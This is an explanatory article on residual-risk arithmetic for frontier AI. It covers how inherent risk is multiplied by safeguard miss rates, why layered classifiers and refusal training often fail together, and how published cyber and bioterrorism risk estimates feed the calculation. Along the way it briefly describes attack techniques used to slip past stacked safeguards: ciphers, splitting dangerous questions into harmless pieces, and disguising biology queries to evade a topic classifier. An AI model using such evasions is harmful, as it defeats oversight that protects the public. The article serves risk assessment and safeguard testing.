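# Residual Risk Arithmetic for Frontier AI: Multiplying Inherent Risk by Safeguard Failure Rates

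## What the residual risk calculation is

Residual risk is the risk that remains when safeguards such as filters, training and monitoring are in place. Companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) rely on the idea when they want to release a model with a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons. The calculation multiplies the risk that the model would pose without safeguards by the fraction of harmful attempts that the safeguards fail to stop, then compares the product with the amount of risk that someone has decided to tolerate. Most of the difficulty lies in one assumption about how safeguards fail and in finding reliable numbers to multiply.

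An invented example shows the whole calculation. Suppose that 200 people or groups a year make a serious attempt to use a model for some severe harm. An attempt here means one actor's whole effort, which may take many requests (single queries to the model). If the model assisted fully, each attempt would have a 0.5% chance of ending in a severe outcome. The *inherent risk*, the risk that the model would pose at its capability level with no safeguards credited, is then

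200 × 0.005 = 1 severe event a year.

Three *layers*, that is, safeguards meant to stop the same harm, stand in the way. An input classifier (a separate model that screens what users type) misses 10% of attempts. An output classifier, which screens the answers, also misses 10%. Refusal training, which teaches the main model to decline harmful requests, misses 20%. These percentages are *miss rates*: the probability that a layer fails to stop a harmful attempt that reaches it. The *joint miss rate* is the probability that every layer fails on the same attempt, and the usual way to get it is to multiply:

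0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.002

residual risk = inherent risk × joint miss rate = 1 × 0.002 = 0.002 severe events a year

That is one event in 500 years. The *risk tolerance* is the highest level of risk allowed, stated as a frequency or yearly probability of a defined harm. In the example it is 0.01 a year, or one event in 100 years. The residual risk is a fifth of that, so the model passes.

The *required joint miss rate* is the highest joint miss rate that keeps the residual risk within tolerance. It equals the tolerance divided by the inherent risk, which here is 0.01 / 1 = 0.01. Any set of safeguards that together miss at most one attempt in a hundred would be good enough.

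### Where independence comes in

Counting attempts gives the same result. There are 1,000 attempts over five years. The input classifier misses 100, the output classifier misses 10 of those 100, and refusal training misses 2 of those 10. Each of the two fully assisted attempts that remain has a 0.5% chance of causing a severe event, so the expected number of severe events is 0.01 in five years, or 0.002 a year.

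But the 100 attempts that got past the input classifier are not a random sample. Many may use a cipher or split a dangerous question into harmless-looking pieces, and a trick that gets past one classifier may well get past the next. If the output classifier's 10% miss rate comes from a test on harmful attempts in general, it may miss more than 10% of this harder group. Multiplying the rates is correct only under *independence*, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the probability that another fails.

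For example, two tossed coins both land tails a quarter of the time. If two people instead read the same coin, each still reports tails half the time, but they also report tails together half the time. Each person's record looks normal on its own, so the dependence appears only when someone compares the two records toss by toss.

The three layers in the example could have separate miss rates of 10%, 10% and 20% whether they fail independently or tend to fail together. All three cannot fail together more often than the best layer fails, so the joint miss rate is at most 10%. At that rate, the residual risk would be 0.1 severe events a year, ten times the tolerance. The same three measurements are therefore compatible with a residual risk well below the tolerance or well above it. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered guardrails around generative AI, calls independence "an engineering aspiration,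 not a default fact", because layers that share training data, base models or infrastructure fail together.

### Defense in depth and the Swiss cheese picture

Engineers use the term *defense in depth* for using several layers of protection so that harm requires all of them to fail. The practice is much older than AI. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) traces it to nuclear reactor safety and cybersecurity, and finds similar approaches in aviation, chemical plants, biosecurity and the design of nuclear weapons. In all these fields, failure is very damaging, the systems are complex, and nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. The US nuclear regulator's description covers access controls, physical barriers, "redundant and diverse key safety functions" and emergency response. Diversity matters because two copies of the same pump can break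 for the same reason.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, argue for layering safeguards because no known technique for making AI safe is reliable enough by itself when the possible harm is catastrophic. They compare one technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently and harm requires all of them to fail, the probability of harm is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that all ten fail together, the probability is 10%. The ten techniques can therefore be a hundred million times better than the single one, or ten times worse. Dung and Mai also examine which AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions, and tentatively find considerable overlap.

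Most people first meet defense in depth through a picture by the psychologist James Reason, who drew an organisation's defenses as slices of Swiss cheese, one behind another, each with holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) describes how hospitals read the picture. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and a patient, and each hole is a weakness. The holes "open and close at random", and harm follows when they all happen to line up. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) explains the idea with infectious disease. Vaccines, masks and hand-washing each let some infections through, but together they cut the risk substantially. However, the layers can fail together, because someone who refuses the vaccine may also refuse the mask and so lack two of the three.

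If the holes open at random and each slice's holes are independent of the others', the probability that they all align is the product of the probabilities for each slice. *CivicShield* (2026), a seven-layer design for protecting government chatbots, applies this calculation to "independently-designed layers". It multiplies the layers' failure probabilities and concludes that each added layer makes a successful attack exponentially less likely. But the multiplication requires layers that fail independently, which independent design does not guarantee. Two teams that never spoke to each other can train classifiers on similar data that miss the same attacks.

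*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, lists the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because the model assumes random failure when risk depends on how the parts of a system connect. Perneger's history of the drawing supports this criticism. A 1997 version set unsafe acts and workplace factors at right angles to the path of the accident, presumably because each weakness had its own causes. The famous 2000 version appears to be a simplification that leaves out those causal pathways. It shows the holes but not their causes, so it cannot show that two holes have the same cause.

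Professionals disagree about what the drawing means. Perneger surveyed 85 people, most of them in health care quality work, who considered themselves familiar with it. When asked how to make the system safer, 76 chose plugging a hole and only 27 chose adding a slice, even though defense in depth consists of adding slices. The respondents were volunteers, so the results may not hold for the whole profession, but the drawing is clearly an imprecise basis for a numerical estimate.

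AI developers have nonetheless taken up the practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers and developers increasingly study and deploy systems that combine safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, as in the running example. The report adds that attackers still get past safeguards at a high rate. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) call the reasoning used with such systems "the Arithmetic of Independence". Their subsection that does the calculation is followed by one on where it fails.

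### SaferAI's framework

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the most explicit published account of how the parts of the calculation fit together. It comes from SaferAI, an organisation that studies and rates AI developers' risk management, and it adapts the practice of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The procedure starts from a risk tolerance, which ideally combines probability and severity per unit of time, as in the paper's example of "less than X% chance of $Y million in economic damage per year". Where severity is hard to measure, the tolerance can instead be a yearly probability attached to a described scenario.

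Nobody can directly measure a model's yearly probability of causing a catastrophe, so the framework uses two proxies that a developer can measure. A *key risk indicator* (KRI) is a proxy for risk, usually a capability score. A *key control indicator* (KCI) is a proxy for how well the safeguards work. If the model reaches a KRI threshold, the safeguards must reach the corresponding KCI threshold. If the developer cannot get the safeguards to that level, development stops until it can.

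A risk model connects a test score to a frequency of harm by laying out a step-by-step scenario with a probability on each step. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts, for instance, which hacking tasks an AI model would have to perform before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company rose by ten percentage points. Those tasks are the KRI.

Tolerance, KRI threshold and KCI threshold are bound together, and in the framework's words "setting any two parameters determines the third". The running example shows why, with the inherent risk in the place of the KRI and the joint miss rate in the place of the KCI:

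| What someone has settled | What follows |
|---|---|
| Tolerance 0.01 a year, inherent risk 1 a year | The safeguards may jointly miss at most 1% of attempts |
| Tolerance 0.01 a year, joint miss rate 0.002 | The inherent risk may rise to 5 severe events a year |
| Inherent risk 1 a year, joint miss rate 0.002 | Whoever releases the model accepts 0.002 severe events a year |

A regulator would presumably like to work from the top row, deciding what risk is tolerable and then deriving the safeguards. Campos and colleagues think the middle row is closer to frontier developers' actual position. Few safeguards exist against the worst risks, so developers must take the safeguards more or less as given, but they can still vary capability. The bottom row describes a developer that never states a tolerance but implicitly sets one through its choice of safeguards.

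Campos and colleagues give a fictional example of paired thresholds. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, the developer must maintain "cyber security level 3" to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. The example includes a capability score, a safeguard level and a risk limit. However, the security level grades how hard the model is to steal, and the example does not give the fraction of theft attempts that level 3 would stop, so a reader cannot calculate whether the risk is below 1%. Campos and colleagues concede that, with current methods, they cannot yet show rigorously that a given key control indicator (KCI) threshold keeps risk below the tolerance.

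They also want a KCI to "summarize the effect of combined mitigations in a single number". This is useful because a developer can work out how much protection it needs before choosing the means, just as the running example arrives at 1% before considering classifiers. But a single number does not show how the layers combine. One safeguard that misses 1% of attempts would meet the requirement, and so would three independent ones that each miss 21%. The figure of 0.002 might come from testing all three layers together, in which case it already reflects any failures they share. It might equally come from multiplying the results of three separate tests, which assumes that the layers fail independently. The number looks the same either way, so anyone who receives such a KCI needs to ask how its owner got it.

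### The same calculation without numbers

Written-out calculations are rare. The claim they support is common, because it is built into the purpose of risk management, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe as eliminating risk or reducing it "to an acceptable level". Suppose a developer announces that its model has a dangerous capability but that its safeguards bring the risk down to an acceptable level. It has said that some inherent risk, multiplied by some joint miss rate, comes out below some tolerance. It has left out all three numbers. (A developer that says its model lacks the capability makes a different claim, namely that the inherent risk is already tolerable, and needs no layers to support it.)

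A reader can replace "acceptable" with a number. If they believe that the unprotected model would cause one severe event a year, and they would tolerate one a century, then "acceptable" means that the safeguards together miss no more than one attempt in a hundred. The developer can try to show that this is true, and an outsider can try to refute that claim.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. All three numbers needed for the calculation were missing. No developer expressed its tolerance as a product of probability and severity; xAI, for example, named a level of deaths and damage without a probability. No developer published probabilities or severities for its risk models, which are needed to calculate inherent risk. None set a measurable threshold for its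 safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards). Half of the twelve scored 10% or less on showing that their pairs of thresholds keep residual risk within tolerance.

These scores call for some caution. SaferAI wrote both the scoring criteria and the assessment. Stelling and colleagues read only public frameworks, so a company that does the calculation internally would get no credit for it. Anthropic has also replaced the version of its framework that they scored. Still, outsiders have only the public documents, and they can't check a multiplication whose factors nobody has published.

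Anyone doing the calculation openly must first settle the units, because a tolerance in dollars or deaths cannot be compared with a count of attempts. They must then measure what each layer misses and establish which attempts reach it. They also have to test whether layers fail together from common causes and, if so, decide what to use instead of the plain product. The inputs can also change, because attackers try again and adapt, and a more capable model can raise the inherent risk while weakening the safeguards. Finally, they must carry the uncertainty in every input through to the result before comparing it with a tolerance or with a developer's assurance that its layers are enough.

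## Putting the tolerance and the inherent risk in the same units

In the running example, the tolerance and the inherent risk are both measured in severe events per year, so one can be divided by the other. Published limits and risk estimates are seldom so directly comparable. A limit may be in dollars while the estimate is in deaths, or the limit may cover a whole industry while the estimate covers one kind of attack.

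### What a tolerance must specify

A tolerance has to define the harm precisely enough that people could count the events. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) counts an outbreak as an epidemic only if it kills more than 10,000 people within three years, a definition that includes COVID-19 but excludes the anthrax letters of 2001.

It also needs a period, or some other measure of exposure. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit from the US aviation regulator: failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours. If aircraft flew continuously, that would be once in 114,155 years for a single aircraft and about once in 11 years for a fleet of 10,000. Comparing the limit with a yearly tolerance therefore requires knowing how many hours the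 fleet flies each year.

For the same reason, it matters whether the tolerance covers one developer or all of them. If ten developers each release a model that just meets a limit of 0.01 severe events a year, the public faces 0.1 a year. If 0.01 is the limit for all ten together, each developer's equal share is 0.001. The attempts must then be divided too. If 200 attempts are spread evenly, each model faces 20 and has an inherent risk of 0.1, so the required joint miss rate is still 1%. But attackers may all choose the model with the weakest safeguards. That model would face all 200 attempts with a tolerance of 0.001, so its safeguards could miss only 0.1% of them.

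Frequencies and probabilities are nearly interchangeable for rare events but not for common ones. If severe events arrive at random at an average of one a year, about 37% of years have none, so the yearly probability of at least one is 63%. Dividing the tolerance of 0.01 by this probability, instead of by the frequency of 1, would allow the safeguards to miss 1.6% of attempts when the limit should be about 1%.

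Proposals for frontier AI mostly describe the form of a tolerance without setting the number. Campos and colleagues' limit, a 1% yearly chance of $500 million in damage, comes from a fictional example. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, suggest that regulators compare developers' risk estimates with predefined tolerances, but they leave the level to policymakers. According to Murray and colleagues, developers' own frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, not for risk. Righetti cites $100 billion as the line for "severe harm" in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, but a tolerance needs a yearly probability as well as a size of loss. None of the twelve developers' frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored combined the two.

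### Building the inherent risk

Inherent risk is itself a product:

actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × severity of a success

In the running example, each of the 200 actors makes one attempt a year, and the severity factor is 1 because each success is one severe event. If the tolerance were in deaths or dollars, the severity factor would be the average number of deaths or dollars per success.

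Only the difference that the model makes counts as the model's risk. Some actors would succeed without it, and no safeguard on the model could stop them. The running example treats that unassisted chance as negligible. Suppose instead that 120 actors would try anyway, and that the model attracts 80 more and raises everyone's chance of success:

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
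| Actors who make an attempt in a year | 120 | 200 |
| Attempts per actor | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a severe outcome per attempt | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Severe events a year | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The model adds 0.88 severe events a year. A common shortcut, multiplying the difference between the two success chances by 200, gives 0.8, which is too low because the 80 newcomers would not have tried without the model.

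Safeguards reduce only the added risk, since an actor whom they stop can still fall back on the unassisted route. Take the simpler case in which all 200 actors would try anyway. Call their unassisted chance of success p₀ and their assisted chance p₁, and let the safeguards miss a fraction m of attempts. The expected number of severe events is then

200 × [m × p₁ + (1 − m) × p₀] = 200 × p₀ + m × 200 × (p₁ − p₀)

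The 200 × p₀ events happen whatever the developer does, so the joint miss rate should multiply only 200 × (p₁ − p₀).

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank guide, applies the same idea to testing and says evaluators should find out how a model's performance changes a credible route to harm. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed procedure for authorising AI systems, defines incremental loss as the loss with the system minus the loss in a stated baseline, so it can be negative. The baseline needs to be stated because the result depends on it. A new model may add a lot of risk compared with a world without AI, but almost none if a rival already offers an equally capable model. If every developer uses its rivals' models as the baseline, none of their calculations will include the risk they create together.

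Dividing the tolerance by the inherent risk gives the required joint miss rate. Both are measured in severe events a year, so the units cancel and leave a fraction of attempts, which is 0.01 / 1, or 1%, in the running example. If the inherent risk were 10 events a year, the safeguards could miss only 0.1% of attempts. At 0.1 events a year they could miss 10%, which the input classifier achieves alone. At 0.01 or less, the model would need no safeguards against this harm. A tenfold error in the inherent risk therefore causes a tenfold error in the miss rate the developer requires of its safeguards.

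### SaferAI's nine cyber models

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public attempt at such an estimate for hacking. It models nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates an expected loss in dollars a year by multiplying the number of actors, the attempts per actor per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

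The team first estimated a baseline with little or no help from AI, using threat reports, case studies and expert review. They then split each attack into steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it, all of which the attacker must complete. They connected the steps to two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each quantity's probability distribution depends on the quantities feeding into it. BountyBench is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them.

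For each step, experts estimated the attacker's chance of success given success at the previous step, so multiplying the estimates is valid even if the steps depend on each other. Miss rates from separate tests of each safeguard can't be multiplied this way unless the safeguards fail independently.

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each quantity, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They discussed their answers and then estimated again. One scenario, ransomware against small companies, required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the role of five different experts, and a human expert looked for implausible values. A simulation then repeatedly drew values from all these distributions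 and multiplied them.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI systems of October 2025 raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The apparent decreases in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies, are doubtful. Murray and colleagues attribute them partly to the language model rating AI tools as a hindrance to skilled attackers, and partly to its ranges, which tended to be narrower than the baseline's.

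Humans and the language model both estimated the small-company scenario, so their answers can show how much the choice of estimator matters. Their probabilities differed by less than 6% on average, but the language model's estimates of quantities such as the number of actors were up to 70% lower. Murray and colleagues report that the resulting estimates of the total increase in risk can differ by more than a factor of ten. A developer that switched from the human estimates to the language model's could therefore relax its required joint miss rate about tenfold without changing its own model.

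The intervals are also wide. The human experts' distribution for total risk is so skewed that more than three quarters of the simulated results fall below the mean. The tails of the experts' distributions grew heavier as the assumed capability rose. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

The estimates don't account for AI safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to the model's dangerous capabilities, because determined users can still get past the safeguards of frontier models. They suggest that a later version could multiply by the probability that an attacker gets such access. That probability would be the joint miss rate, which the current risk models in effect set to 1. Past attack success rates already reflect the victims' ordinary defenses, so the estimates do account for those.

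Comparing these estimates with a tolerance still takes some care, because nine narrow scenarios do not add up to all cyber risk and an expected loss does not show how the loss is spread. An average loss of $5 million a year could mean losing $5 million every year or a 1% yearly chance of losing $500 million. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A limit like Campos and colleagues' requires that probability.

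### GovAI's bioterrorism estimate

Righetti, at the non-profit research organisation GovAI, converted a possible test result into the risk that one to five people, acting without a state or terrorist organisation, engineer a virus and cause an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors: the number of people with the necessary education and money, the share who could make a virus in a laboratory, the share who could also do it outside one without being stopped, the share who would try, the chance that a release becomes an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow.

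Suppose a controlled trial found that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory work, and that an expert panel judged AI-assisted attack plans satisfactory. Righetti estimates that the number of people able to engineer a virus would rise from 89,000 to 981,000. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) reviewed the analysis and gave their own figures. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals:

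| | Baseline | With AI assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15–13%) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic, reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| Expected deaths a year, reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The central figures agree, which is encouraging, but the reviewers were responding to Righetti's analysis and may have anchored on it. If AI also helped people find new dangerous viruses, Righetti's estimate would rise to 50,000 expected deaths a year. The scenario excludes other attackers and weapons, so the total biological risk would be higher still.

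These figures can be used directly in the calculation. As an illustration, suppose the tolerance is a 0.1% yearly chance of such an epidemic. Righetti's central estimate is that AI adds 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance, so the safeguards can miss at most 0.1 / 0.85, or about 12% of attempts. At the top of the interval, where the yearly chance is 13%, they can miss only about 0.8%. Safeguards that miss 5% would therefore meet the tolerance under the central estimate but far exceed it under the high one.

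Righetti assumes no further mitigations on the AI system. The estimate does include some protection from outside the system, because the factor for operating without being stopped covers DNA suppliers' screening of orders and detection by the police. Adding DNA screening as a separate layer would therefore count it twice.

### Mixed units

Classifier tests often measure the miss rate per request, while the required joint miss rate is a share of attempts. Suppose a classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests, an attempt consists of 50 such requests, and the attacker needs only one to get through. If misses are independent, the attacker succeeds in 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or 4.9%, of attempts. That is almost five times the running example's 1% limit, even though the per-request miss rate is a tenth of that limit.

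Writing the unit next to each number makes the mistake visible. Srivastava requires that every rate or loss be stated with its exposure unit, such as a request or a session, and its denominator.

The two numbers can be mismatched even when both are in dollars. Righetti values the 12,000 additional expected deaths a year at about $100 billion and suggests that this would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the $100 billion is an average over many possible years, most of which have no epidemic, while OpenAI's threshold, as Righetti cites it, is the size of a loss. An epidemic that killed millions would presumably cross that threshold however unlikely it was, so crossing it does not show whether the risk is tolerable.

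### Safeguards counted twice

A capability test can underestimate a model's capability because the model refuses to take part. A developer that derives the inherent risk from that result and then multiplies that risk by the miss rate of refusal training counts the same refusals twice.

In the running example, refusal training misses 20% of attempts. Testing the model with its refusals active might therefore suggest an inherent risk of 0.2 severe events a year when the true figure is 1. Multiplying 0.2 by the joint miss rate of 0.002 gives a residual risk of 0.0004 events a year, a fifth of the correct figure of 0.002. The required joint miss rate would also appear to be 5% instead of 1%.

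Refusals in the transcripts of a capability test are the obvious sign that it measured safety training and not only capabilities. *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an OpenAI exercise on planning violent attacks tested GPT-5's safety training rather than its capabilities. That is an outsider's reading, but a developer could settle the question by repeating the test on a version of the model without refusal training.

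### Arithmetic on labels

Many risk registers contain entries such as "high risk, strong control, medium residual". Residual risk cannot be calculated from these words because they have no fixed values. If "high" covers anything from 0.1 to 10 severe events a year, and "strong" covers joint miss rates from 0.1% to 5%, the residual risk could be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.5 events a year. The tolerance of 0.01 lies inside that range, so a reader cannot tell from "medium" whether the model passes.

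Labels can also put risks in the wrong order, a criticism that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made of risk matrices in 2008. Suppose model A has an inherent risk of 0.2 events a year and a joint miss rate of 6%, while model B has an inherent risk of 9 events a year and a joint miss rate of 4%. Under the same bands, both are "high" risk, but only model B has a "strong" control, so it looks safer. But its residual risk is 0.36 events a year, 30 times model A's 0.012. Replacing the words with scores from 1 to 5 and multiplying them does not fix this, because a score of 4 does not necessarily represent twice as much as a score of 2.

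There are still good reasons to keep labels. Touzet and colleagues point out that precise numbers are not always feasible, partly because the science of measuring AI is underdeveloped. The UK's National Risk Register scores impact and likelihood in categories so that officials can compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks, which helps in deciding what to examine first. In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe a compromise from Wisakanto and colleagues, in which each likelihood label stands for a stated band of odds. An analyst can then multiply the endpoints of the bands and report the resulting range.

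Some harms, such as damage to public trust, have no natural unit. For these, Srivastava allows an estimate of the probability that the harm reaches a stated level, but never multiplies ordinal ratings.

### Recording the result

Srivastava gives credit only for tested controls when calculating residual risk, and records the result as an upper bound or an explicit abstention, "never silently zero". R-BED is one independent researcher's proposal, and Srivastava states that nobody has validated it empirically, but the rule is easy to apply.

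Suppose the three miss rates in the running example come from separate tests. Even if those rates and the inherent risk are exact, their product, 0.002 severe events a year, assumes that the layers fail independently, so it is not an upper bound. Without evidence of independence, the developer should credit only the best single layer and enter "at most 0.1 a year". If the developer can't defend any upper limit on the inherent risk, it should abstain. Abstaining does not count as passing, because Srivastava's rules bar a developer from fully deploying a system while a claim about a severe harm is unresolved.

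## Measuring what each layer misses and how the layers are arranged

In the running example, the safeguards may jointly miss at most 1% of attempts, and multiplying their separate miss rates gives 0.2%. Whether the true figure is close to 0.2% depends on how each layer handles the attempts that got past the others. The chain rule of probability takes this into account, and it holds whether or not the layers fail independently:

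joint miss rate = P(input classifier misses) × P(output classifier misses, given that the input classifier missed) × P(refusal training misses, given that both classifiers missed)

The last two factors are *conditional miss rates*. A *solo miss rate* is a layer's miss rate on harmful attempts in general. The example's 10%, 10% and 20% are solo rates, so multiplying them uses solo rates where the chain rule requires conditional ones.

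Suppose a tester runs the same 1,000 attempts in both ways:

| | Each layer tested alone | Each layer tested on what got past the layers above it |
|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | misses 100 of 1,000 | misses 100 of 1,000 |
| Output classifier | misses 100 of 1,000 | misses 40 of 100 |
| Refusal training | misses 200 of 1,000 | misses 20 of 40 |

The solo miss rates are still 10%, 10% and 20%, but 20 of the 1,000 attempts get past all three layers. The joint miss rate is therefore 2%, and the residual risk is 0.02 severe events a year, twice the tolerance.

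Conditional rates also determine how much an extra layer helps. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) gives the gain as the existing layer's miss rate multiplied by the share of those misses that the new layer catches. In the table, adding the output classifier cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4%, but the rate would have fallen to 1% if the layers failed independently. A layer whose failures overlap with the others' helps less than its solo test suggests, but it still helps if it catches anything they miss.

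### Testing a layer on what got past the others

To measure a conditional rate, the tester runs harmful attempts against one layer and passes only the attempts that layer misses to the next. The chain rule works in any order, but the easiest order to use is the one in which the system handles a request. Refusal training then comes before the output classifier, because the classifier has nothing harmful to screen until the model gives a harmful answer. To measure the output classifier's solo rate, the tester needs a model that complies with harmful requests, such as a version without refusal training.

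Published jailbreak results may cover only one layer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), safety reports on two recent models, both state that the company attacked the main model without the classifiers that surround it in production. The results are relevant to refusal training's solo miss rate, but they do not show how many of the successful jailbreaks the classifiers would have caught.

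Miss rates also depend heavily on the attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small model that anyone can download, and used automated searches to find prompts that would elicit 100 harmful behaviors. One safeguard, a filter that looks for improbable text, had a miss rate of 0% against prompts that ended in a machine-optimized string of characters and 100% against fluently worded prompts. If two layers' miss rates were measured under different attacks, multiplying them doesn't give the combined miss rate for either attack.

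Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three tests that are easy to confuse. A tester can attack each safeguard on its own with prompts optimized against it, give all the safeguards the same prompts, or attack the assembled stack. Using the chain rule to multiply failure rates requires testing every safeguard on the same prompts. Only an attack on the assembled stack shows what a deployer faces, because attackers look for prompts that get past the whole system, and some safeguards change a prompt before passing it to the next.

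One safeguard, a guard model trained to recognize harmful prompts and answers, provided most of the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. Attacks on those six combined succeeded 57% of the time. When each of the six was attacked separately, all of them failed on the same behavior 47% of the time. Multiplying their separate attack success rates would have predicted 14%.

Much of the gap between 14% and 47% comes from counting the same failures six times. The attack failed 26% of the time even with no safeguards, and those failures lower every success rate in the product. A tester can avoid the repeated counting by measuring misses only on attempts that would succeed against the unprotected model. The experiment used small models and single-message attacks, so its percentages do not carry over to frontier systems.

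### Why multiplication is tempting

Separate tests are much cheaper. If a layer misses a fraction *m* of attempts, the chance that it stops *n* attempts in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. A tester who observes no misses can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most *m* once that chance is 5% or less:

| Claim | Attempts needed, with no misses |
|---|---|
| Input classifier misses at most 10% | 29 |
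| Output classifier misses at most 10% | 29 |
| Refusal training misses at most 20% | 14 |
| All three claims, tested separately | 72 |
| The layers jointly miss at most 1% | 299 |
| The layers jointly miss at most 0.2% | 1,497 |

A developer that tests each layer separately and multiplies the miss rates can report a joint miss rate of 0.2% after 72 tests. Showing directly that the joint rate meets even the required 1% takes 299 tests. Multiplying takes fewer tests only because it assumes the layers fail independently. None of the 72 tests puts an attempt through more than one layer, so they can't show whether the layers fail together.

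Measuring conditional rates takes many more attempts. The 29 attempts used to test the output classifier must be ones that the input classifier missed, and at a 10% miss rate it takes about 290 attempts to find them. The 14 used to test refusal training must have got past both classifiers, which takes about 1,400 attempts if the classifiers fail independently. That is nearly as many as the 1,497 needed to show a 0.2% rate directly.

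Each of these attempts is also supposed to represent an actor's whole effort. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, the safety report on an assistant that can use websites and other tools, estimates that someone pursuing a biological weapon would have to probe the model for weeks or months. Running 299 realistic attempts of that length would take a huge amount of work, so testers have to use shorter substitutes.

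A developer with adequate safeguards could easily fail a zero-failure test. For example, a stack whose true joint miss rate is 0.2% has only about a 55% chance of stopping all 299 attempts. The attempts must also be a fair sample of what attackers would do, because stopping 299 rewordings of one jailbreak shows little more than stopping it once.

### When catches multiply instead of misses

Multiplying miss rates assumes that an attempt missed by one layer goes on to the next, and that any layer can stop it. Some systems instead use a first tier that needs few resources to screen everything, and a more resource-intensive second tier to examine only what the first flags. Such a system stops an attempt only if both tiers catch it, so the catch rates multiply.

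A detector's *recall* is the share of harmful cases that it catches, or one minus its miss rate. With recalls of 0.95 and 0.85:

caught = 0.95 × 0.85 = 0.81

missed = 1 − 0.81 = 0.19

Someone who mistook the two tiers for separate barriers would calculate 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.75%, which is about 26 times too low.

OpenAI used this arrangement for ChatGPT agent in July 2025. A fast classifier checked whether content concerned biology, and if it did, a reasoning model checked whether it was dangerous. OpenAI reported recalls of 0.960 for the topic classifier and 0.838 for the reasoning model. Together they catch 0.960 × 0.838, or 80.4%, and miss 19.6%, whereas multiplying their miss rates would have given 0.65%. An attacker who disguises a biology question well enough to get past the topic classifier also avoids the reasoning model, although OpenAI wrote that an attacker would need to bypass the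 agent's refusals and "all layers of system protection".

The 19.6% combines recalls from two different test sets, so it does not estimate how often the system failed in use. OpenAI tested the topic classifier on material resembling ordinary traffic and the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases, including jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. The monitor probably does better on easier material, while the topic classifier may do worse on disguised questions. The system also scanned user messages, tool calls and final answers, which gave it several chances to catch a harmful exchange. For the larger GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI has since added classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can interrupt an answer.

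Dependence between the tiers matters much less under escalation. If both recalls held for the same set of cases, the combined miss rate would be between 16.2%, the weaker tier's own rate, and 20.2%, the sum of the two tiers' rates. If detectors with the same recalls were separate barriers, they could jointly miss anywhere from 0% to 4% of cases.

Real systems combine these arrangements. In ChatGPT agent, refusal training could stop an attempt by itself, so the two-tier monitor counts as a single layer behind it. The main model alone gave unsafe answers to 12.1% of the hard prompts written by testers with biosafety-related PhDs. If the monitor's failures were independent of the model's, the system would miss 0.121 × 0.196, or about 2.4%. This figure again combines different test sets.

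The arrangement alone can decide whether the running example passes. All of these figures assume independence:

| Arrangement | Joint miss rate | Severe events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer can block | 0.2% | 0.002 |
| The output classifier checks only what the input classifier flags, and refusal training can block by itself | 3.8% | 0.038 |
| The system blocks only if at least two of the three layers object | 4.6% | 0.046 |

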